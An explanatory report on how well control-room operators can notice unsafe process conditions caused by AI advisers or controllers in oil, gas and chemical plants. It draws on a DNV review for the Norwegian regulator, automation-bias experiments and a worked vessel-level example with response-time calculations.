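# How well human operators can detect unsafe conditions caused by AI in industrial processes

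## What is an AI-induced abnormal condition, and why may a person have to notice it?

Refineries, chemical plants and drilling rigs run physical processes that can kill people when they go wrong. For decades, software has done most of the routine work in them by reading sensors, comparing the readings with target values and adjusting valves, pumps and motors. Operators, usually in a control room, supervise the process and intervene when necessary. Companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems, mostly models that learn from plant data or simulations. Some advise the operators, and others control part of the process directly.

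Like any software, an AI system can produce a wrong output. If that output pushes the process towards danger and no alarm sounds, the operator may be the only safeguard left. Havtil, the Norwegian authority for offshore safety, commissioned a review of AI risks from DNV, a quality assurance and risk management company. In that review, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) expect that detecting unsafe conditions will in many cases be the main challenge in using AI safely, especially where a plant relies on a person to detect them.

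### From an AI output to an accident

An AI-induced abnormal condition is a departure from normal operation caused by an AI system's output. The output may be a command, which moves equipment directly, or advice, which changes the process only once an operator acts on it. Many such departures are harmless, but the process is in an unsafe state when its condition can escalate into an accident unless something stops it.

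In an invented example, liquid flows into a vessel and leaves through an outlet valve, and an AI controller sets how far the valve opens. The liquid level is normally 50% of the vessel's height. Above 80% it is unsafe, because liquid can spill into pipework meant for gas. A sensor reads the level once a minute, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so about two in three readings fall within 1 point of the true level. An operator's correction to the valve takes 2 minutes to work.

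Suppose the controller closes the valve a little too far. Less liquid leaves than arrives, so the level rises. At 56%, the deviation (the difference between the actual value and the value expected in normal operation) is 6 points. The process is not yet dangerous, but the AI's command has already put it in an abnormal condition. Above 80% the vessel is unsafe, and if the level keeps rising, liquid enters the gas line and can wreck the equipment downstream. The safety margin (the distance between the operating value and the value at which the process becomes unsafe) is 30 points at the start. To keep the vessel safe, the operator has to act at least 2 minutes before the level would reach 80%.

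If the AI had only recommended the valve setting, the chain would have included one more step, because an operator would have had to accept the recommendation. The chain can also unfold much more slowly. Markussen and colleagues describe AI that decides when equipment needs maintenance. If it makes the intervals too long, necessary work is not done, and the risk of an accident grows over months. They say the danger depends on what people use the AI's information for, whether anyone can detect the problem independently, and whether enough time remains to detect it and respond.

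### Advice, control and safety functions

The same report uses "safety-related system" for safety systems, control and monitoring systems, advisory systems, planning systems and condition-monitoring systems. It groups them because a wrong output from any of them can contribute to an accident, although only safety systems exist to prevent one.

For the operator, the important distinction is between advisory systems, control functions and safety functions. An advisory system analyses data and suggests what to do. A control function runs the process in normal operation. A safety function is a separate system that can override the control function to bring the process to a safe state, often by shutting it down. On the vessel, an advisory system would suggest a valve setting, a control function would move the valve, and a safety function would shut off the inflow if the level got too high.

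Examples of AI advising operators are easy to find. Evonik Oxeno, a German company that makes chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, has introduced models at its Marl and Antwerp sites that recommend operating conditions within seconds. Operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, and in one distillation process daily steam consumption fell by 6% on average after operators got a dashboard based on such a model. Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot in Singapore that gives operators and engineers estimates of catalyst life in "open loop", meaning that the output goes to people and does not control equipment. World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026) reports that Aker BP is extending its use of AI that analyses camera images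 from drilling to help identify an unstable wellbore. Equinor uses AI and 24,000 sensors to monitor more than 700 rotating machines, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026).

AI is also used to control processes. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) installed several AI agents that directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. The agents learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) on a simulator of the plant before engineers connected them to the real one. Yokogawa claims that they cut the use of steam and of amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) by 10% to 15% and significantly reduced manual intervention by operators. These are early results from the supplier, which was still evaluating the installation. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations*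 (2026) reports that Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, completed a proof of concept with Honeywell for AI-powered autonomous operation in a live plant.

At Fadhili, the plant's existing safety and interlock functions stayed intact underneath the AI, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. This fits the expectations of Markussen and colleagues, who point out that international standards such as IEC 61508 set very strict requirements for software in safety functions, and that the logic of these functions is simple enough to make AI's extra complexity hard to justify. They do not rule out that AI might one day be used as a supplement to trigger a safety function that only a person triggers today.

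The rules are much looser elsewhere. In the petroleum industry, the strict requirements apply to the independent protections rather than to the functions that normally run the process, and few established standards exist for advisory systems. So AI enters first where the requirements on software are least demanding, and the plant relies on other protections to deal with its mistakes. A system that starts as advisory can also come to control the process. Evonik is developing automated transfer of its models' results to the plant control systems, which would remove the operator's review unless the company adds it back.

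Many petroleum companies lack a full overview of the AI systems they develop, buy or use, including AI inside suppliers' products, according to Havtil surveys described in PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí*, a Vietnamese report on the regulator's audits. An operator is unlikely to suspect a model they don't know about. Companies have similar problems with ordinary automation. Havtil observes in *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* that the industry does not always change its work processes as it adopts automated solutions. Havtil's *Aker BP Yggdrasil industrial ICT safety instrumented functions*, an audit that covered the operators' control room, found four breaches of the rules, including one in how the company had qualified automated sequences. In December 2025, Havtil also ordered Equinor to show that Novos, a system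 for automated drilling control, meets the requirements before adopting it on further installations. Offshore reports that Equinor had not changed its qualification of Novos since an audit in 2022, while the system spread to more rigs.

### Why an AI fault may raise no alarm

Engineers define in advance the conditions that trigger an alarm, such as the level passing a set limit or a sensor no longer sending data. A model's wrong output often meets none of these conditions. Commands to open the vessel's valve to 40% and to 45% are equally valid in form, so the number alone doesn't show whether a command is a mistake. Most of the causes that Markussen and colleagues list can produce such mistakes.

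One cause is poor training. A model may learn from too little data or from biased data, or it may fit the noise in old data so closely that it does badly on new data (overfitting). Plants record a lot of normal operation but few faults and accidents, so data are scarce for the situations where a mistake would do the most harm. In the extreme case, the training data don't cover a situation at all. If the liquid in the vessel starts to foam and the training data contained no foam, the controller still calculates a valve position from its inputs. Havtil's *AI on the fast track*, the regulator's summary of the DNV review, calls it "far from certain" that an alarm would follow.

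*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, a presentation by Bergh, a Havtil specialist, to fellow regulators, gives a hypothetical example from drilling. A kick is an inflow of fluid from the rock into the well, and it can end in a blowout. In the example, a company lets AI carry out the response once it detects a kick, but the training data contain too few unusual cases. The system fails to recognise the combination of measurements that indicates a kick, so the response never starts. Yokogawa, a supplier, defines its kind of AI as able to handle situations that it has not previously encountered, though only "to a certain extent".

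Model deterioration is slower. As the valve wears, the feed changes or staff alter a procedure, the model continues to reflect the plant as it used to be. Its error may grow a little each week, without a sudden change that anyone would notice. Bad input data can mislead both the controller and the operator. If the level sensor drifts and shows 50% when the vessel is at 60%, the controller steadily holds the wrong level, and the operator's screen may also show 50%.

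Software errors can stay hidden for years until a particular sequence of inputs triggers them. Engineers cannot test every combination, and Markussen and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to calculate the probability that serious errors remain. When an error does occur, the program may keep running with a wrong result. A processor that stops completely is usually easy to notice because its signals stop too, but degraded hardware that keeps running can produce faults that look like software problems. The list also includes cyber attacks and errors in the interaction between people and AI.

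Designers can partly address this lack of warning by monitoring the quality of incoming data or having the model attach a confidence level to each prediction. Markussen and colleagues want systems to warn operators when the displayed information may be wrong. Such checks work for problems the designer anticipated. An ordinary high-level alarm on the vessel would also sound eventually, whatever had closed the valve, if its sensor read correctly, but by then the level would have risen through part of the 30 points.

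AI may make a plant's condition harder to judge, even for an attentive operator. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Abnormal Situation Management*, Wheatley (2025) argues that once AI is part of many functions in a plant, the people who supervise it will struggle to tell changes in the process from changes that the AI makes in response. On the vessel, if inflow rises and the controller opens the valve to compensate, the level can stay at 50%. The only number on the screen then looks normal, even when the valve is nearly fully open and the controller can do little more. Wheatley, an engineer with more than 35 years in control and safety systems, makes this argument in a conference abstract and presents no data.

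Markussen and colleagues regard many of the unwanted states that AI causes as a special case of those that faulty software has always been able to cause. They expect AI to make the detection problem worse without fundamentally changing it. If they are right, decades of research on people who supervise ordinary automation is also relevant to AI.

### Barriers and the bowtie diagram

Norwegian petroleum regulation is based on the assumption that things will go wrong however well engineers design a system, so it requires barriers, which are technical, operational or organisational measures that prevent an accident or limit its consequences. Havtil's letter to the industry, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), confirms that the existing rules are technology-neutral and apply equally to AI.

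Engineers often draw barriers in a bowtie diagram. The unwanted event is in the middle, with its possible causes on the left, its possible consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides. The table follows the version that Markussen and colleagues drew for AI and adds the vessel.

| Part of the diagram | What it contains | On the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, far left | Poor training, bad data, model deterioration, software and hardware faults, attacks | The training data contain no foaming liquid |
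| Preventive barriers, left | Regular tests of the model, checks on incoming data, comparison with a tool that works differently, limiting AI to advice | An engineer compares the AI's valve setting with a conventional calculation |
| Unsafe condition, centre | The AI's data or command has made the operation unsafe | The level passes 80% |
| Recovery barriers, right | Manual override, an independent control function, a safety function that shuts the process down, restrictions on where people may be | The operator takes over the valve, or a separate system stops the inflow |
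| Outcome, far right | Dangerous well incidents, cranes that move dangerously, spills | Liquid enters the gas line and wrecks equipment |

An operator can intervene before or after the unsafe state begins. An operator who notices the rise at 60% prevents that state, but by 82% it has already begun and the operator is trying to stop it from escalating.

Markussen and colleagues do not count a manual override as an independent barrier if it runs on the same hardware as the AI, whatever the cause of the problem. They add that overrides, independent control functions and shutdowns will work regardless of the cause only if someone or something can detect the unsafe condition early enough and independently of the system that contains the AI. One advantage of keeping people out of the danger zone is that it needs no detection.

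Independent detection requires a person to recognize that an unsafe condition has arisen, but not to diagnose its cause. In its summary, Havtil goes further and asks for detection of the condition's "existence and cause". The original wording makes better sense for an operator under pressure, because someone who sees the level heading for 80% can stop the inflow at once and find out afterwards whether the model, the valve or the sensor caused the problem.

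### A shutdown with its own sensors and a shutdown that needs a person

Many safety functions need no human. They use their own sensors to measure pressure, temperature, load or some other quantity, and act when a reading crosses a fixed limit. According to Markussen and colleagues, if such quantities are enough to describe where the process is safe, one may be able to argue that AI in the control function does not harm safety, because the safety function will act whenever the AI drives a quantity out of its safe range. For example, a second level sensor on the vessel, with its own logic and its own inlet valve, would respond to an unsafe level without the operator having to notice anything.

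Other unsafe conditions cannot be detected with such fixed limits. A kick, for example, may be visible only in a combination of measurements. The safety function is then activated only if a person concludes from all the available information that something is wrong. For such cases, Markussen and colleagues call for a detailed risk analysis of the control function, covering which unwanted conditions could arise, how people could observe them if the control function raised no alarm, and whether an operator could realistically act in time. Using AI in the control function makes this even harder to demonstrate. A company that introduces AI may have to replace the human trigger with an automatic one, which requires more sensors and more advanced logic. Standards also give little credit to a barrier that depends on a person.

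Some processes can't be made safe by shutting them down. A floating drilling rig, for example, holds its position with computer-controlled thrusters and would drift if they were switched off. Such operations need an independent control function that can take over, and often only an operator can decide when it should. AI that only gives advice can also leave detection to the operator. The control function may be sound and technically separate from the AI, but if an operator follows bad advice and the control function raises no alarm, detection depends on how well that operator understands the process.

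Aviation, railways and car manufacturing instead develop the control function itself, in their most critical systems, to a standard high enough that it can be trusted to run continuously. This is by far the most demanding strategy, and Norwegian petroleum suppliers have little experience with it. Yet Markussen and colleagues see the petroleum industry drifting towards a "grey area", where growing automation makes ordinary control functions critical to safety although nobody developed them to that standard. Operators then have to compensate for the shortfall. Bergh reports that Havtil sees companies assuming that humans will always intervene if AI fails.

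A real vessel this simple would probably have an automatic shutdown. The example omits it, which reduces the operator's task to reading the level once a minute and deciding whether something is wrong.

### What DNV claims about the operator, and on what grounds

According to Markussen and colleagues, a person who observes process measurements and related information needs enough time to make good judgements, and deep insight into the process, to detect abnormal situations. Process insight means understanding how the process works, which on the vessel would include knowing how the level responds to the valve. They write that such insight will "in most cases be more important than insight into how AI works", and later in the report they call it "far more valuable". Whatever the operator's level of knowledge, they add, abnormal situations may be difficult to identify manually if the deviations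 from the normal process are relatively small, and this may be a problem if the plant also runs with small margins to unsafe conditions.

Process insight matters more in most cases, though not all, and the comparison is about an operator who must draw conclusions from raw measurements because no independent system raises an alarm. The same chapter describes insight into an AI system's reasoning as essential for monitoring it effectively when its recommendations or actions affect safety. The two statements are compatible if the first is about noticing that the process has gone wrong and the second is about supervising the AI, but the report does not make that distinction clearly.

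All of these claims are expert judgement in a literature review. Markussen and colleagues searched databases and journals, studied regulations and standards, and assessed existing practice, with some help from a language model whose contributions people checked. They ran no experiment and did not measure how often operators notice anything. They cite much research on how people supervise automation elsewhere in the chapter, but no study for their claims about time, process insight and small deviations. Incident investigations do not yet provide evidence either. Bergh reported in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated a petroleum incident involving AI and that there were no clear criteria for reporting one. She agrees with much of the DNV report, but her agreement adds less support than an uninvolved person's would, because she was Havtil's contact person for it.

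Some of these claims need more evidence than others. Few would dispute that detection takes time, but how much time is an open question. Arithmetic alone gives some support to the claim about small deviations. On the vessel, a rise of 1 point is no larger than the typical noise in a reading, so even an expert cannot reliably detect it from a single reading. The claim about process insight has no such support. Testing whether one kind of knowledge helps more than the other requires comparing operators who have one with operators who have the other.

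## How often do operators notice that the automation is wrong?

In simulations of process control, the share of participants who missed an error by the automation has ranged from about 5% to 80%, depending heavily on whether they had seen the automation fail the same way before. Most participants were engineering students and the automation was conventional software, so these percentages can't simply be applied to AI in a plant. The experiments are more useful for showing how people miss errors, including people who check the automation as instructed.

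### Why people miss errors

Suppose the AI controller on the vessel closes the outlet valve too far, so the level rises by 1 point a minute, and no alarm sounds. If the margin is 30 points and a correction takes 2 minutes to work, the operator has 28 minutes to notice and act.

One obstacle is loss of vigilance, in which attention fades while someone watches for a rare event. The operator may still look at the screen every minute but, after hours of readings close to 50%, fail to notice a reading of 57%.

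Complacency means checking the automation too little because it has worked well so far. An operator who looks only every 10 minutes sees the level at 60% and at 70%, then looks again too late. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. It is partly reasonable for an operator with several tasks to give the least attention to the one that has never gone wrong.

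Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough against other evidence. If an AI adviser attributes the rising level to a brief surge in the inflow and recommends leaving the valve alone, an operator may agree even though the flow meter shows no surge. This is a commission error, in which the operator follows a wrong output. In an omission error, the operator does nothing because the automation gave no warning. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey treat both errors as results of automation bias. For a plant, the type of error matters more than its label, because operators are prone to commission errors when AI only advises and to omission errors when it controls the process without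 raising an alarm.

Operators can also be out of the loop, meaning that they no longer follow the process closely because automation runs it. Such an operator may see 60% on the screen straight away but need longer to understand what it means, because they don't know where the valve stood an hour ago or whether the inflow has changed. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of highly automated plants, where operators spend long periods monitoring and then suddenly become critical when an alarm goes off. If an AI fault triggers no alarm, operators do not get that prompt.

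### Faults without an alarm

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes the experiment closest to a silent AI fault. It used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that resembles control-room work. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other quantities within their target ranges, but occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor fails. An automated aid then normally raises an alarm, names the cause and suggests what to do. Participants can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values, each of which stays hidden until they click on it and disappears again after 10 seconds. Meanwhile, they have to record one reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appears at random.

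The analysis covered 23 engineering students. All had practised for four hours without the automated aid, and all had heard that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two out of ten faults during training. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the participants who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before a quantity had gone beyond the outer limit of its target range, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training.

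When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%, so experiencing one real failure had an effect that the warning did not.

In the two minutes before each of the earlier faults, the participants who had only heard the warning called up about 14 readings a minute on average, compared with 19 in the other group. Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in earlier checking between the people who caught the first missed alarm and those who did not. However, the groups were so small that each participant accounts for roughly 10 percentage points, and the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. Even so, four out of five people missed a fault while actively checking the data, which is a poor result for a safeguard.

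In AutoCAMS, the equipment failed and the aid gave no warning, whereas an AI-induced abnormal condition starts with the AI itself. The two can look much the same to a person watching the readings, because in both cases a value drifts without an alarm. Most of the other AutoCAMS results cover an easier situation, in which an alarm goes off and the aid then gives the wrong diagnosis.

### Wrong diagnoses

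Bahner and colleagues also tested this easier situation with the last fault of their experiment. The participants knew something was wrong and only had to check the aid's explanation, but 74% ordered the wrong repair.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a larger version of this experiment with 56 engineering students, 42 of whom had an aid that diagnosed faults. The other 14 diagnosed every fault themselves. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so many of those who followed the aid could probably have found the cause themselves if it had offered no diagnosis.

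Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar contrast in an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. They had 80 student volunteers fly a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aided volunteers had much lower response rates than those who relied only on the flight instruments.

When the aids in AutoCAMS were right, participants who used them diagnosed nearly 100% of the faults correctly, against 91% in the group without an aid. The aided participants were also faster and found the work less demanding. If people follow 43% of an aid's wrong diagnoses and make no other mistakes, the aid has to be wrong about one time in five before they misdiagnose as many faults as the unaided group did. A company that looks only at overall accuracy would therefore be right to install such an aid. But if the company also relies on the operator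 to catch the aid's errors, it has to allow for the 43% of wrong diagnoses that operators follow.

### Checking without noticing

People's failure to check the wrong advice only partly explains why they followed it. The simulation logs every click, so the experimenters could see whether a participant had called up all the readings needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had not checked everything needed | Had checked everything needed |
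|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | About 80% of those who followed it | About 20% of those who followed it |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who noticed the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because the numbers puzzled them. People who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace, even though the data clearly contradicted the aid.

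The second experiment tested 88 other engineering students. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown. Five participants had checked all the necessary readings but still accepted the diagnosis. Four of them could not correctly recall what they had just seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. The fifth knew that the data contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 participants who caught the error, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

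Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The participants kept checking but stopped paying attention to what the checks showed. Five people are a small sample for a theory, and faulty recall afterwards doesn't prove inattention at the time. Still, the slower pace of the people who noticed the error in the first experiment supports this explanation. Manzey and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the mode indicator of their flight management system but still made errors about the mode.

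This is a problem for plants that rely on a confirmation step to catch bad AI advice. A log may show that the operator opened the right displays before pressing "accept", but it can't show whether they took in the numbers.

People also skip more checks when the checks take more effort. In the first experiment, participants made nearly 98% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to test a diagnosis, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system and see how it reacted. Over time they stopped looking at readings that were useful but not necessary. Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient, and in AutoCAMS it was, because only nine kinds of malfunction could occur and the participants had learned the signs of each. It would be riskier with an AI system that can fail in ways nobody has listed, since the first sign may be in a reading that operators have learned to skip.

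The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely, even between similar experiments by the same Berlin group. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report on the experiment with 88 students, gives a range of 20% to 75% in the previous studies. Because the share varies this much under controlled conditions, no single figure can serve as the rate at which people catch errors.

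### What seeing a failure changes

The experiment with 88 students also tested whether people become more careful after seeing the aid fail. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The others saw only correct diagnoses until the final one. Among the students who had not seen an earlier failure, 9 of 44 (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 (5%) among those who had.

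Half of the participants in each group saw 5 correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one and half saw 20, but this made no significant difference. Among those who had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 made the error after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20, a gap small enough to be chance. If correct diagnoses make people careless, most of the effect may already be there after the first few, or it may take far longer than an afternoon to develop.

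After an early failure, participants' trust in the aid dropped sharply and recovered slowly as correct diagnoses accumulated, but their checking did not decline as trust recovered. Participants who had worked through all 20 correct diagnoses after an early failure made 97% of the necessary checks, compared with 92% for those who had not experienced an early failure. The difference lasted for the whole session of about two hours. Whether it would last for months in a control room is unknown.

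People who see an aid fail also seem to become more careful only about that kind of failure. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants who had seen the aid miss faults in training became better at noticing faults that raised no alarm, but followed the wrong diagnosis as often as everyone else. In an earlier experiment by the same group, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch the system more closely while the aid reported nothing. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each function of an aid separately, but note that an older study found that distrust spread from one function to another.

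An operator who has seen a plant's AI controller mishandle a bad sensor reading may not be on guard when the same controller misreads foam. Training would have to cover the main ways the system can fail, but a company can only train operators for failures it has thought of.

Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic and state that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS results support them on instructions. Every participant had been explicitly warned to cross-check the aid, but many still made errors by following it. Training that exposed participants to failures helped much more, but 18% of those who received it still missed the silent fault.

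### Whether more automation makes errors harder to catch

Automation can take over different amounts of a task, from collecting and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. Researchers call this amount the degree of automation, and they disagree about how much it affects people's ability to cope when the automation fails.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. They found that as the degree of automation rises, people do better in routine operation and their workload falls, but they are less aware of the situation and perform worse when they have to take over. This is called the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

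Griffiths and colleagues tested the pattern with 204 undergraduates in a simulation of air traffic control. Half of the students had automation that highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and they had to decide for themselves whether the aircraft would come too close. The other half had automation that resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. The students whose automation resolved conflicts itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones it missed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved. A 12-second delay would hardly matter on the vessel, where a new reading arrives once a minute, but it could matter in a faster process.

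Manzey and colleagues describe a similar pattern among professional pilots, in an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on ice forming on an aircraft in flight. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both improved the pilots' decisions when the information was right. When it was wrong, the pilots made worse decisions than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that it was wrong. Their decisions suffered more with the aid that recommended actions.

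Other experiments found no sign that the most automated aid was the most dangerous. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment compared an aid that only gave a diagnosis, one that also listed the necessary actions, and one that carried out the actions once the participant agreed. The shares who followed the wrong diagnosis were 43%, 50% and 36%, differences that could easily be due to chance in groups of 14. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues with essentially the same simulation, people coped better after a complete failure if they had used the most automated aid, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. However, that aid gave them a fixed period in which to veto its actions, so they were under different time pressure from the other participants, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

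Part of the disagreement may come from which tasks the automation took over. All three aids in Manzey and colleagues' experiment supplied the same diagnosis, and the error was to accept it. The extra automation acted only afterwards, so it had little opportunity to make this error more likely. But when all the aids were switched off at the end, the participants who had carried out the actions themselves were better at stabilising the system by hand than at the start, while those whose aid had done it for them were slightly worse, though no worse at diagnosing faults. This suggests that people lose readiness mainly for the parts of a job that they no longer do. If so, an operator who reviews an AI's valve settings and enters them by hand should stay better at controlling the vessel manually than one whose AI moves the valve, but may be just as likely to accept a wrong setting.

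Studies also disagree partly because they measure different things. The air traffic experiment shows that a person can respond more slowly and still catch as many errors. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have found exceptions to the lumberjack effect and that the theory has critics, and they call for realistic tests with experts. Until such tests settle the matter, a lower degree of automation is a plausible way to keep operators faster and more practised, but it is much weaker as protection against wrong advice.

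Every three minutes, the students in the same experiment rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation on a ten-point scale. When students rated their workload one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. When they rated their fatigue one point above average, they were 1.4 times less likely to do so. Higher trust was associated with better performance, whereas an earlier study by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses. The experiment also did not reproduce several of the earlier study's other results, so companies should be wary of using ratings like these to predict when an operator will miss something.

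### How far the results carry over to control rooms

AutoCAMS is more demanding than most laboratory tasks, and Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students roughly similar to the people who operate such systems. Their students had practised for hours and passed a test on the possible faults. But they lacked years of experience with a particular plant, had no colleagues to consult and faced no consequences if the simulated crew ran out of oxygen. Experience may well help an operator recognise a strange reading, but it doesn't make anyone immune to complacency or automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in experts, and found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

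Faults were also more frequent in the simulations than in most plants. Bahner and colleagues' participants dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes, and they knew that the aid might fail. An operator on a quiet night shift may wait weeks for a fault, and may never have seen the AI make a serious mistake. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about loss of vigilance, which develops over long stretches in which nothing happens. Manzey and colleagues warn that their study may underestimate how much people's manual performance suffers, because effects that build up over months or years in real work had only a few hours to appear.

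However, other features of the simulations could have made errors harder to notice than in a real control room. Participants had to click to see each reading and had a second and third task to attend to, while a control room can show important values all the time. A wrong diagnosis also came without warning, in a system they had known for only two or three days. It is unclear whether real operators would do better or worse overall. The comparisons within each experiment, such as the one between people with and without an aid, are more likely to apply to real operators than the percentages are.

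*Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025), a dissertation on flight-deck failures, drew on 496 incidents from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Incident reports from real work can show how professionals get into difficulty with automation, but not how often, because nobody reports an automation error that no one noticed, and few people would report one that they corrected within seconds.

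AI may also make errors that are harder to see than those in AutoCAMS, where the readings always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. If a machine-learning model sets a valve slightly wrong, the readings may not clearly show the error for some time. Testing this would require people in a realistic control room to supervise a model that sometimes errs, with no alarm to alert them.

Amazu and colleagues' experiment has some of these elements. Their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, and one group of 23 had an AI system to support their decisions. But the three test scenarios began with failures in the plant itself (pressure control, nitrogen supply and temperature control), and participants had to respond to the resulting alarms. The experiment therefore measures whether AI helps operators once they know something is wrong. To measure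 whether operators notice an AI error, the experimenters would have to make the AI cause the problem and leave the alarms off.

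## How much time does an operator need, and how much is there?

An operator can notice an AI error and still be too late to correct it. If the level in the vessel rises by 3 percentage points a minute, an operator who reacts at 76% cannot keep it below 80%. The level passes 80% in just over a minute, and a correction to the valve takes 2 minutes to work.

Whether the operator succeeds depends on how the time needed compares with the time available. The time needed is how long the operator takes to notice the deviation, understand it and act. The time available runs from the start of the deviation to the last moment when action can still prevent harm.

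### Comparing the two times

The operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening, decide what to do, and do it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for estimating how often operators fail at a task, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), uses the same four steps and adds a fifth, coordination between teams. This takes extra time whenever the control room has to ask someone in the plant to turn a valve by hand.

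The time needed for diagnosis depends partly on which actions the operator can take. An operator can stop the inflow to the vessel without diagnosing the cause, but one who is expected to keep the plant running has to find out what to correct, and may also hesitate before choosing an expensive shutdown. Contradictory information also slows diagnosis. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion. The paper argues that an AI system that reports only that a malfunction has occurred is easier to fix than one that gives misleading information.

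The time available is easier to calculate. At 3 points a minute, the level crosses the 30-point margin in 10 minutes. A correction takes 2 minutes, so the operator has 8 minutes to start one.

The time needed has no single value, because some operators are faster than others and the same operator is faster on some days. The useful figure is therefore a probability:

P(too late) = P(time needed > time available)

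Suppose that the median response time for this fault is 5 minutes and that response times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. A lognormal distribution has no negative times and a long tail of slow responses. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.6, about two-thirds of responses take between 2.7 and 9.1 minutes, and one in 20 takes more than 13. The 8-minute deadline is ln(8/5)/0.6 = 0.78 standard deviations above the median on the log scale. About 22% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so that share of responses comes too late.

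The result changes sharply with the speed of the fault:

| Rise in level | Time until 80% | Time available | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a minute | 30 minutes | 28 minutes | 0.2% |
| 1.5 points a minute | 20 minutes | 18 minutes | 2% |
| 3 points a minute | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 22% |
| 6 points a minute | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 80% |

The operators are equally fast in every row. Halving the rate of rise from 3 points a minute to 1.5 more than doubles the time available, because the correction takes 2 minutes in both cases. At 15 points a minute, the operator would have no time.

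The response times here are invented, but the comparison gives a way to test an otherwise vague requirement. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) cites a definition of meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". Whether 8 minutes is adequate depends on how many late responses the company can accept.

The time available also depends on how the company divides the work. Markussen and colleagues call a system time-critical if its tasks require rapid action within a limited time. They point out that whether a system is time-critical depends heavily on the context and on how designers divide tasks and decision-making authority between the system and the operator. An AI adviser that suggests a new valve setting once an hour may leave the operator plenty of time to check each suggestion. If the company later lets the same model move the valve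 every few seconds on the same vessel, the operator's deadline can shrink to minutes.

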